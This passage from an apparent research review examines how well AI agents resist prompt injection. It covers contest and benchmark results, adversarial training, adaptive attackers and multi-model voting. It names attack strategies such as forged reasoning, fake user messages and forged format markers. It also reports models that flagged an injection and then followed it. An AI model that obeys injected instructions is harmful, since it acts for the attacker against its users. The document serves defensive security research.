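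The capability scores may also not match the models as they ran in the contest. Most scores came from the research organisation Epoch AI, while the contest ran most models with reasoning switched off. Any score that Epoch AI measured with reasoning on would overstate the model's capability in the contest. CAISI concludes more cautiously that robustness "did not correlate uniformly with model capability", which leaves room for a real trend with many exceptions.

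### Size without parameter counts

Evidence about size is weaker still, because developers of the leading closed models rarely publish parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in a model). OpenAI, for example, has not published one for GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o. Researchers must rely on names such as "mini" and "nano", which indicate relative size only within a family, or on price, which also depends on hardware and profit margins. Bazinska and colleagues plotted b3 results against price and, for open-weight models, against the total number of parameters. Both plots showed only a limited trend. Even a published count can be ambiguous. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token.

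A few studies have compared models of known size. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks such as fixing bugs and setting up servers, using injections the researchers wrote themselves. The table gives attack success rates for pairs of models from the same developer. OpenAI keeps its parameter counts secret, but Nano is the smallest version of GPT-5.

| Smaller model | Attack success rate | Larger model | Attack success rate |
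|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.7% | Gemma 3 27B | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.9% | Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4% | GPT-5 | 26.3% |

The larger model was more robust in two pairs and less robust in the other two. GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a step it had to complete before the user's task, then carried out both.

*RIPA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, found an even sharper reversal. Llama 3.3 70B obeyed every type of injection in every run, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B never obeyed the type that openly told it to override its instructions. The small model still fell for injections that imitated the structure of its input. The study covered only five models, which also differed in family and training, and concluded only that size alone does not make a model robust. In *BASIS* (2026),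 which tested six open models, the effect of size depended on how strongly the developer's prompt template was worded. Gemma 2 2B was one of the exceptions, holding up relatively well even with weak templates.

### Trends within a family

The best evidence in the competitions that capability helps comes from comparing models by the same developer. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, so the success rate fell as capability rose. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. Judging by the names, Nova 2 Lite is probably the smaller model. If so, this result suggests that capability helps, rather than size.

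The Claude trend is partly a result of the contest's concealment rule. When the Claude models took the harmful action, their replies met the remaining criteria in 41.9% of cases for Haiku, 37.1% for Sonnet and 23.7% for Opus. Dividing the success rates by these figures implies that the models took the harmful action in roughly 3.1%, 2.7% and 2.1% of attempts. Opus was still the most robust, but its harmful-action rate was only about a third lower than Haiku's, while its success rate was less than half of Haiku's. Haiku also ran with reasoning on, and the other two ran without it. Anthropic released Opus several weeks after the others, so it may have had better training against injection.

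A trend can hold within every model family and still disappear when researchers pool the families. Suppose two developers each release three models, and developer X trains its models much more heavily to resist injection than developer Y does.

| Developer | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: capability score | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| X: attack success rate | 3% | 2% | 1% |
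| Y: capability score | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Y: attack success rate | 6% | 5% | 4% |

Within each family, the attack success rate falls by one percentage point for every ten points of capability, a correlation of −1. Across all six models, the correlation is +0.05, because Developer Y's models are more capable on average but less well defended, which offsets the trend within each family.

Security training confounds this comparison because it affects robustness and varies between developers along with capability. It could bias the result in either direction. For example, if the developers with the most capable models also spent the most on security, capability would appear to protect models even if it had no effect.

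Nguyen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training matters. They compared Meta's SecAlign models with the Llama models they are built on, using the same 400 combinations of task and attack. SecAlign's training reduced the success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 11.5% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 29.6% to 7.8% for one with 70 billion. Without that training, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, but only by 3.8 percentage points. On these attacks, at least, security training made far more difference than an almost ninefold increase in size.

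Dziemian and colleagues likewise conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. This is plausible, but their data cannot establish it because developers do not disclose how much security training each model received. A stronger test would take several models from each developer, estimate the effect of capability within each family, and compare versions of the same model with and without security training.

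### Larger sets of models

Results from b3, which tested 34 models, give more support to the idea that more capable models resist attacks better. Bazinska and colleagues compared each model's vulnerability with its score on an index of agent skills from the testing company Artificial Analysis. They found a clear correlation: more capable models were generally more secure. But the two most capable models, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked eighth and fourteenth for security.

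Part of this correlation may come from filters. Closed models often run behind extra filters that outside researchers cannot turn off, while Bazinska and colleagues ran the open-weight models without any. If the closed models were also more capable on average, their filters would make capability look more protective than it is. In the later competition, the organisers asked developers to turn such filters off.

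Bazinska and colleagues found no significant advantage for larger models when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, larger models did modestly better in some model families. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how fully attacks achieved their goals, so lower scores mean better resistance.

| Family, with reasoning on | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (full, Mini, Nano) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
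| Gemini 2.5 (Pro, Flash, Flash-Lite) | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| gpt-oss (120B, 20B) | 0.44 | – | 0.45 |
| Claude 4 (Opus, Sonnet) | 0.31 | – | 0.25 |

The gpt-oss models are almost equally vulnerable despite a sixfold difference in size, and the larger Claude 4 model did worse than the smaller one. The largest differences were between developers. With reasoning on, Grok 4 scored 0.20 and Qwen3 32B scored 0.59, a gap of 0.39, while the widest gap within a family in the table is 0.17.

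The Claude 4.5 models also ranked differently in b3. Haiku 4.5 with reasoning was the most secure model tested, ahead of Sonnet 4.5, whereas Haiku was the least robust Claude model in the later competition. Differences between the tests could explain this, since many b3 attacks are direct, the benchmark has no concealment rule, and people wrote its attacks against older models. A trend within one model family may therefore depend on the test.

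*INFUSE*, a newer paper by Nguyen and colleagues, is no more decisive. It found a correlation of −0.28 between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. The paper plotted only 16 of its 19 models, and with that many the 95% interval runs from about −0.68 to +0.25. Including GPT-5, one of the three omitted models, would probably have weakened the correlation because it is capable but had a high attack success rate. Pooling this result with the competition's −0.31 gives about −0.30, with an interval from −0.61 to +0.11. The pooled figure is only a rough guide because the studies used different capability tests and different attacks. A modest protective effect of capability looks more likely than no effect, but these two studies cannot rule out either possibility.

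Rankings may also depend on the software around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues moved successful attacks to different agent software but kept the same model and task, only 22% still worked.

### Capability can also help the attacker

In 2023, more capable models seemed less resistant to injection. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) compared attack success with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Higher-rated models were more susceptible on text tasks, but there was no clear relationship on coding tasks, possibly because GPT-4 recognised some of the malicious code.

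A likely explanation is that more capable models are better at following instructions, including an attacker's, but may also be better at recognizing which instructions to ignore. Early models had little training in recognizing them, so greater capability could make them more vulnerable. Security training since then could have reversed this.

Weak models can also appear robust because they fail at most tasks, including the attacker's. In *INFUSE*, GPT-3.5 Turbo completed only 17.5% of its ordinary tasks. A language model acting as judge found that injections had influenced it in 16.8% of runs, but automatic checks found evidence of the actual harm in only 7.5%. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have started to obey some injections without finishing what the attacker wanted. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested models on injections found on real web pages, and some attacks failed only because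 the model produced no usable output. Small models rarely flagged the attacks, while medium-sized and closed models often did. However, some models warned about an injection and then followed it.

This problem makes the protective effect of capability look smaller than it is. A fairer comparison would include only scenarios in which every model can carry out the harmful action when its user openly asks for it.

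### Reasoning at run time

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they act, which might help them notice that an instruction came from a web page rather than the user. Results from the 2025 competition were inconclusive. Turning reasoning on made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, but giving o3-mini more time to reason made almost no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, was no more robust than earlier Gemini models without reasoning.

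In the later competition's replays, attacks succeeded 30% of the time on Kimi K2 Thinking and 35% on Kimi K2 without reasoning. With 2,449 attacks on each model, the difference is probably not due to chance. The comparison was also slightly biased against the reasoning model, since 211 of the attacks had already broken it and participants had never attacked the other version. But Moonshot released the two as separate models, so the lower rate could come from additional training instead of reasoning.

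The b3 results provide better evidence because Bazinska and colleagues ran many models both with and without reasoning. Most were more secure with reasoning, except two of the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 Nano. The researchers say this contradicts the 2025 competition, but the conflict is limited because Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved with reasoning in both studies, and the o3-mini test compared different amounts of reasoning rather than results with and without it.

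More reasoning does not necessarily make a model more secure. GPT-5 Nano used an average of 3,656 reasoning tokens per request, the most of any model with a reported figure, but was more vulnerable than GPT-5, which used 2,528. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) even found that turning on reasoning for Alibaba's Qwen-Flash raised the success rate of ordinary injections against a banking agent from 33% to 66%.

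The later competition ran most models without reasoning, so its attack success rates may be too high for products that use reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues plan to test models with and without reasoning in their next contest. That should also show whether forged reasoning, the most successful strategy in the later competition, works as well on models that do their own reasoning.

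## Whether training against known attacks stops transfer

If attacks transfer because models share a gap in their training, developers should be able to close it by training on known attacks. That training should also protect against other attacks that exploit the gap, including those written against other developers' models. If the training only teaches a model to recognise particular texts, the known attacks will fail but new ones will keep working. Results from 2026 fall between these outcomes. New models resist almost all the old attacks, and some resist most newer ones too, but attackers who can revise their texts still succeed.

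### Who receives the attacks

After the late 2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave the leading developers the attacks that had worked on their own models. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received the full collection, and the public received only the 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL.

Under this arrangement, the attacks that transfer best go to the developer that needs them least. Anthropic received the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, but the developer of a weaker model received one of those attacks only if a participant had also used it successfully on that model. Most of the attacks such a developer received would probably have failed against a robust model.

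Contest attacks also reach developers indirectly. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker called Shade partly on techniques from the Arena and runs it on new models for their developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such tests during the development of Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection AI.

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. Abdelnabi and colleagues instead published everything from LLMail-Inject, so outsiders can check their results, but developers can also train on the attacks. A future model's resistance to those attacks may therefore be weak evidence that it resists others.

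### A benchmark of transferable attacks

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model, describes a benchmark made from attacks that transfer. The attacks come from the Arena's first round of 2026, in which participants attacked leading models in 28 new scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. The harmful actions include leaking private data, destroying data and sending money. Anthropic removed duplicates and selected 1,130 attacks that had worked on many of the target models. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

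| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic warns that its result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable with the rest because that model was in the contest. This implies that participants had not attacked the other models in the table, so the benchmark measures transfer to new models. The test is hard because it includes only attacks that worked on several models, and a typical contest attack would do worse.

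A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time on Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol's failures were spread evenly, 15 attempts would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.031)^15 ≈ 38%

The actual figure was 20.0%, so the successes must be concentrated in a minority of scenarios. OpenAI's training may have covered some tasks better than others, or some scenarios may be easier to attack.

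The comparison between developers has biases in both directions. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may include filters that make the models look more robust. But Anthropic also helped build the benchmark. If it trained Opus 5 on attacks from the same contest, the result would partly measure resistance to attacks already in the model's training data.

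Anthropic adopted this benchmark after Claude models had scored nearly perfectly for several releases on an older one, built from the spring 2025 contest. Progress against fixed attacks has been fast. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 within ten attempts 33.6% of the time. In December 2026, Gray Swan's tracker listed results from a newer benchmark, Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark 2.0.

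### Later Arena rounds

Gray Swan has turned the late 2025 contest into a series. Reflection lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. A larger contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, opened on 20 October 2026 and released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes.

Success rates from the newer contests may not be comparable with those from 2025. Participants in Indirect Prompt Injection Black attacked agents running in the same software that developers use in their products. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that all models on the public Arena now have guardrails, whereas the organisers of the late 2025 contest had asked developers to switch off their filters. A lower success rate could therefore reflect better filters rather than better training. Having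 fewer skilled attackers would also lower the rate, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models because the work has become more technical.

The most recent contest, the Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Across 24 models, attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures may include jailbreaks as well as injections, because Gray Swan collects both through its contests. They also do not measure transfer, because participants attacked the models directly. Indirect Prompt Injection Black does not measure transfer either, unless the organisers replay its attacks on models that were not in the contest.

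### Training with automated attackers

In adversarial training, a developer exposes a model to attacks and rewards it for resisting them. Human-written attacks are scarce, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a model can quickly overfit to the patterns in a small collection. OpenAI therefore built GPT-Red, an automated attacker that trains alongside the models it attacks.

In each round, the training system picks an agent task, a defending model, a harmful goal and one place for the attacker's text, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real attacker could not control. The defender then performs its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red receives a reward if the defender takes the harmful action, and the defender receives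 one if it resists and finishes the user's task. Reinforcement learning updates both models, so each tends to face a stronger opponent later.

In a controlled experiment on direct injections, a defender became more robust when its attacker kept learning than when the attacker stayed fixed. In early trials with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies, so OpenAI used many defenders. OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red had contributed to each main model since GPT-5.2.

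OpenAI kept some attacks out of training to see whether the protection generalised. It ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also withheld several datasets and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, with a high of 89%. In a separate test of direct injections that forge the model's own reasoning, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

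The result for forged reasoning suggests that training can largely remove a weakness found in models from many developers. But GPT-Red generated both the training attacks and the test attacks, so GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise GPT-Red's versions in particular.

Human-written attacks provide a more independent test. Wallace and colleagues reran attacks from the late 2025 contest that targeted tool-calling agents, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The grader recorded one success, but a human check found this was an error. On Anthropic's newer benchmark, however, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, even against the most robust version of GPT-5.6. The newer attacks are probably stronger, since participants wrote them against later models and Anthropic kept the attacks that transferred best. The benchmark also includes coding and computer use.

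GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly any better than GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark (20.0% against 20.8%), and stronger attacks do not explain this. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-Red's attack success rate fell with each version after GPT-5.3 and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. The additional training may have helped mainly against attacks like GPT-Red's, or GPT-5.5's public service may have had filters that made the model look better than it was. With only 28 scenarios, chance could also hide a modest improvement. OpenAI's results therefore show that adversarial training works against GPT-Red and old human attacks, but they are weak evidence that it reduces the transfer of new human attacks.

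### More attacks can produce a weaker defence

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks makes better training data. They used two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which use reinforcement learning to write injections. They ran both tools against Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B model, trained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, and then attacked both copies with three methods not used in training either one.

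| Tool that supplied the training attacks | Attack success rate during collection | Successful attacks collected | Test tasks hijacked after training, worst of three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

PISmith found far more attacks but produced the weaker defence. He et al. attribute this at least partly to repetition. When a tool finds a strategy that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it earns a reward each time it reuses that strategy. Both tools have ways to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. According to Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, RL-Hammer's creators reported that it could meet its variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands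 of such variants may learn to resist one strategy and remain vulnerable to the rest.

Both trained copies resisted attacks in more than half of the 40 test tasks, which the researchers chose because simple attacks had hijacked an untrained Qwen3-4B in all of them. The results therefore don't show that training on repetitive attacks is worse than no training. The test is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference is roughly −1 to 41 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the team tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

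To reduce repetition, He and colleagues break successful attacks into recurring components that represent strategies, and give their attacker an extra reward when the components it has already found cannot account for a new success. They also train the defender to continue the user's task while ignoring the injection, because a model can otherwise learn to stop working whenever something looks suspicious. After this training, fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on two small models. Adaptive attackers with around 250 tries per task still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks, depending on the model.

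Contest collections could have the same problem. Universal templates were rare in the late 2025 collection, which suggests variety, but the clustering that identified them compared wording rather than strategy. If a few strategies transfer best, selecting attacks for transferability might make a collection even narrower. A developer training on contest attacks would do better to balance them by strategy than to use every successful attack.

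### Fixed texts and adaptive attackers

A model can resist a known text without being robust. Reflection tested 11 open-weight models on tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, using one fixed message that posed as the user and asked the agent to complete the attacker's goal first. It tried the message 949 times on each model. The message never succeeded on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3, but it succeeded 17.9% of the time on the earlier DeepSeek V4 Flash and 43.4% of the time on Inkling 1T. Adding a short warning to the developer's instructions cut Inkling's rate to 1.1%. If a short warning can stop an attack almost completely, a model's resistance to that attack is weak evidence of better training.

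Beam's robustness depends heavily on the attacker. The fixed message succeeded 3.1% of the time. When Gray Swan ran Shade against Beam, with up to 200 attempts per scenario, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but Shade still found a working injection in most scenarios.

Anthropic also warns that fixed benchmarks can create a false sense of security, and its system card includes tests with adaptive attackers. In the coding test, Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario. In the browser test, attacks from professional red-teamers had ten attempts per scenario. The results below are for models with reasoning on and no extra safeguards.

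| Model | Fixed benchmark, success within 15 attempts | Coding scenarios broken at least once | Browser scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 9 of 129 |

Sonnet 5 had the worst score of the four on the fixed benchmark and the best in both adaptive tests. Mythos 5 was almost as robust as Opus 5 on the fixed benchmark, yet attackers broke it in more than half of the browser scenarios. Some of the difference between the fixed and adaptive results may come from the tasks rather than from adaptation. Even so, the models with low transfer rates for old attacks were not reliably the hardest to break with new ones. Filters affected the results more than the choice of model did. With Anthropic's strongest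 safeguards on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5, Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of newly generated attacks on business tasks, provides further evidence that new attacks can still work. The company reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and says it knows of no other benchmark with attacks that succeed against that model. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that models remain vulnerable. But if it is right about Gemini 4 Carbon, a model can resist all the established test attacks and still fail on new ones.

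### Attackers tuned to one developer's models

Adaptive tests are also biased when the attacker was trained on only some of the models. Gray Swan used Claude models as targets when training the version of Shade that wrote injections for Beam, and Reflection cautions against comparing models on the results. The direction of the bias is unclear. Shade may have learned to exploit weaknesses specific to Claude, which would make other models look more robust than they are. But training against robust models can also produce an attacker that is strong against all models, as Yin and colleagues found with theirs.

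Tuning an attack tool on older models can likewise exaggerate progress within one model family. For Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan tuned Shade on an earlier set of models and then used it on the latest ones. With reasoning on, Shade's success rate per attempt fell from 7.03% on Opus 4.8 to 0.56% on Opus 5, but the fall may reflect its tuning on older models. In the computer-use test, Shade trained directly on the test cases, and its success rate fell by almost the same amount, from 7.14% to 0.54%. The tuning is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

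The problem is greater for GPT-Red, since OpenAI used it both to train GPT-5.6 and to measure the model's progress. A fairer test would train a separate attacker against each developer's models, with the same computing budget, and then run every attacker against every model. This would produce a transfer matrix for attackers instead of attack texts. If adversarial training fixes a weakness that models share, a newly trained model should resist all the attackers better, including those trained against other developers' models.

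## What using several developers' models protects against

Training makes models harder to hijack, but new attacks still get through. A company might therefore also use models from different developers, hoping that the same attack won't work on all of them. This may not work, because attacks can transfer from one model to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that "ostensibly independent models may share vulnerabilities", because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. In the late 2025 contest, the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time.

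Using several developers' models can help because many attacks do not transfer between models, especially those that broke weak models. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, suggests sending each request to several models and acting only if a majority propose compatible actions. An injection that hijacks only one model would then do no harm. *Mind the Web* adds that this may work less well if all the models share vulnerabilities.

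Both positions can be right, because the benefit of a second model depends on how the company arranges the two.

### Three arrangements

Suppose an injection has a chance p_A of hijacking model A, a chance p_B of hijacking model B, and a chance p_AB of hijacking both. The last of these is

p_AB = p_A × P(B falls given A fell)

where the second factor is the transfer rate from A to B. If the models failed independently, it would equal p_B.

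A company can let the attacker choose which model to face, require both models to agree before anything happens, or divide its tasks between them. The table gives the chance of harm from one injection when p_A is 0.5% and p_B is 1%. The first arrangement has two rows because the attacker may get only one try or may be able to try both models.

| Arrangement | Chance of harm | Models fail independently | 44% of attacks that break A also break B |
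|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker chooses one model | the larger of p_A and p_B | 1% | 1% |
| Attacker tries both, and one success is enough | p_A + p_B − p_AB | 1.495% | 1.28% |
| Attacker must hijack both | p_AB | 0.005% | 0.22% |
| Company sends a share w of tasks to A and the rest to B (here w = ½) | w × p_A + (1 − w) × p_B | 0.75% | 0.75% |

Transfer raises the risk 44-fold when the attacker must hijack both models. It makes no difference when the attacker picks one model or when the company divides the tasks between the models. Transfer helps the defender slightly when the attacker can try both, because an attacker who needs only one success gains nothing from a second.

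The same reasoning applies to larger groups. The weakest model sets the risk if the attacker can choose, and the weighted average sets it if the company divides the tasks. If every model must fall, the risk is

p_1 × P(2 falls given 1 fell) × P(3 falls given 1 and 2 fell) × …

The later factors are probably larger than the earlier ones, since an attack that has already broken two models is likely to be strong. Each extra model therefore adds less protection than the one before.

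### When the attacker can choose the model

An attacker can choose which model to target when a service offers its users several models, or when agents built on different models all read the same inbox and each has permission to send money. In these cases, adding a model never reduces the risk. Going by the contest rates, a company that used Opus 4.5 and then added Gemini 2.5 Pro would raise an attacker's chance of success from 0.5% to 8.5%.

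The research nonprofit FAR.AI argues that the safety of a group of models against jailbreaks depends heavily on its weakest member, because an attacker refused by a strong model will probably try others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak for each of four leading models. An attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58 to develop for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. The argument is convincing for jailbreaks, because anyone can open an account with any developer. It applies less often to injections, where the company usually decides which model reads the attacker's text.

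*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, reports that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider, so that one provider's failure does not take down every application. This protects well against outages. But a hijacked agent usually keeps running and looks normal, so nothing prompts the software to switch to the backup. Against injections, the backup only adds another model that an attacker may sometimes face.

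### When the attacker must hijack every model

Diversity helps most when two models receive the same material and the software acts only if both propose the same action. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is

0.5% × 1% = 0.005%

or one attempt in 20,000. Adding model B has then cut the risk a hundredfold compared with using A alone. If 44% of the attacks that break A also break B, the chance is

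0.5% × 44% = 0.22%

or about one attempt in 450. Adding B has only roughly halved the risk.

An attacker who made 1,000 separate attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success against A alone, an 89% chance against both models with this much transfer, and a 5% chance against two independent models.

The benefit also depends on which model the company started with. Attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so about 0.22% to 0.41% of attempts would succeed against both Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

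| Starting model | Added model | Risk before | Risk after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5% | 0.22–0.41% | 21- to 39-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.5% | 0.22–0.41% | 1.2- to 2.3-fold |

Even if every attack that worked on Opus also worked on Gemini, only 0.5% of attempts would succeed against both, so adding Opus would still reduce Gemini's risk 17-fold. Most of that protection comes from Opus's robustness rather than from differences between the two models. Replacing Gemini with Opus would give much the same protection at a lower cost.

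These calculations are illustrative and depend on several assumptions. The 44% is the lowest rate in the Opus row and comes from only 44 attacks. The 1% is the contest success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the same developer as Opus, so the 0.5% and 1% rates don't represent two different developers. The contest's concealment rule also lowers the success rates, but software that compares the models' actions would ignore the reply. The relevant figure for Opus is therefore the roughly 2.1% of attempts in which it took the harmful action.

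Another assumption is that both success rates describe the same pool of attacks. If they did, the joint risk would be the same whether it was calculated from the attacks on Opus or from those on GPT-5. But the attacks on Opus imply a joint risk of at least 0.22%, and those on GPT-5 imply at most 0.07%. Adding GPT-5 might therefore reduce the risk of using Opus alone by a factor of about two, or by seven or more, and the contest data are not enough to determine which.

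Finally, the calculations assume that the attacker sends a text written for one model. An attacker who knows that two models will read the text can revise it until it works on both, and the transfer rates of old attacks are weak evidence of how hard that is.

### Majority votes and checkers

The majority vote that *Mind the Web* suggests is weaker than requiring every model to agree. With three models, an attacker needs to hijack only two, and the risk is

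p_AB + p_AC + p_BC − 2 × p_ABC

Suppose one of three voting models is as robust as Opus, the other two each fail 8% of the time, and half the attacks that break one weak model also break the other. The two weak models then outvote the robust one in 4% of attempts, which is eight times the failure rate of the robust model alone. A company that relies on a vote for protection should not fill it with weak models, even if they come from different developers.

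Comparing several models' proposed actions also requires a way to decide whether they match, and *Mind the Web* uses another language model for this. A model that checks another model's work is a separate obstacle only if the attacker cannot hijack both with the same text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested injections against models that grade other models' answers. The most effective attack succeeded up to 73.8% of the time, and attacks transferred between open models at rates of 50.5% to 62.6%. Running several models also costs more and slows the agent down.

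### When the company divides the tasks

A company might instead use one developer's model for email and another's for coding. An attack then has to succeed against only one model, so the expected share of hijacked tasks is the average of the models' failure rates, weighted by their shares of the work. Dividing tasks equally between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would give an average of 4.5%, nine times the rate for Opus alone.

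Using different models can still reduce the chance that all agents fail at once. Suppose an attacker sends one text to all of a company's agents. If they all run on model A from the first table, the text hijacks all of them 0.5% of the time and none of them otherwise. If half run on model B instead, the text hijacks all of them 0.22% of the time, but it hijacks at least half of them 1.28% of the time. An insurer that covers many companies may prefer frequent small losses to rare losses that affect all its customers together, but a single company whose agents can each do serious damage probably would not.

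An attacker who targets many organisations can also send more than one text. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose measuring diversity by how many texts the attacker needs:

systemic robustness = (fewest attacks that together break a chosen share of the models) ÷ (number of models)

If one attack breaks six of ten models and another breaks three more, two attacks are enough to break 90% of the group, and the score is 0.2. If every attack breaks only one model, the attacker needs nine, and the score is 0.9. Finding the smallest number of attacks is impractical for large models, so the researchers search for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat on the rest.

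Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried this on programs that recognise handwritten digits. Groups with different architectures took more attacks to break than groups that differed only in their starting values or training settings. The researchers then trained 20 varied programs on one teacher's labels. Fewer attacks could then break 85% of the group, although each program on its own was about as easy to attack as before. They reported that language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from Claude Opus also scored lower than the models they started from. The attacker in these tests can see inside the models, unlike a contest participant, so the scores do not predict how many hand-written injections an attacker would need. But they show why individual success rates are a poor measure of diversity.

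### Attacks that fail on other developers' models

Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL, none of which worked on any closed model. These are the clearest examples of attacks that using several developers' models can block. A company that required Qwen3 VL and any one of those closed models to agree would have stopped all 95.

The 95 attacks failed on Claude and GPT models, which is unsurprising because those models resist most attacks. But they also failed on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were nearly as vulnerable as Qwen3 VL in the replays (51% and 45%, against 53%). Differences in overall resistance cannot easily explain those failures, so some of the attacks probably exploit weaknesses that Qwen3 VL has and the other models lack. Some may just be unreliable, which single replays cannot show. The organisers also chose these 95 attacks because all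 of them had failed elsewhere. Many of the other 181 attacks in the Qwen3 VL collection worked on at least one closed model.

The same applies to weaknesses specific to one developer's format. Forged markers, for instance, often hijacked GLM-4.5 only when they matched its format. An attacker who does not know which model will read a message has to guess the format. If the company picks one of several models at random for each task, the attacker's success rate is again an average, this time over right and wrong guesses.

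It is unclear how much that uncertainty hinders an attacker. Arena participants broke every model without knowing its name, but they could see each response and revise their attacks. Someone who sends a single email to a stranger's assistant gets much less feedback. But an attacker can often find out which model a product uses, or try several formats in different messages. Keeping the model secret may therefore stop casual attackers without doing much against determined ones.

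### Independently written software

Engineers have debated this kind of redundancy since the 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. This helps most if the programs fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in their paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

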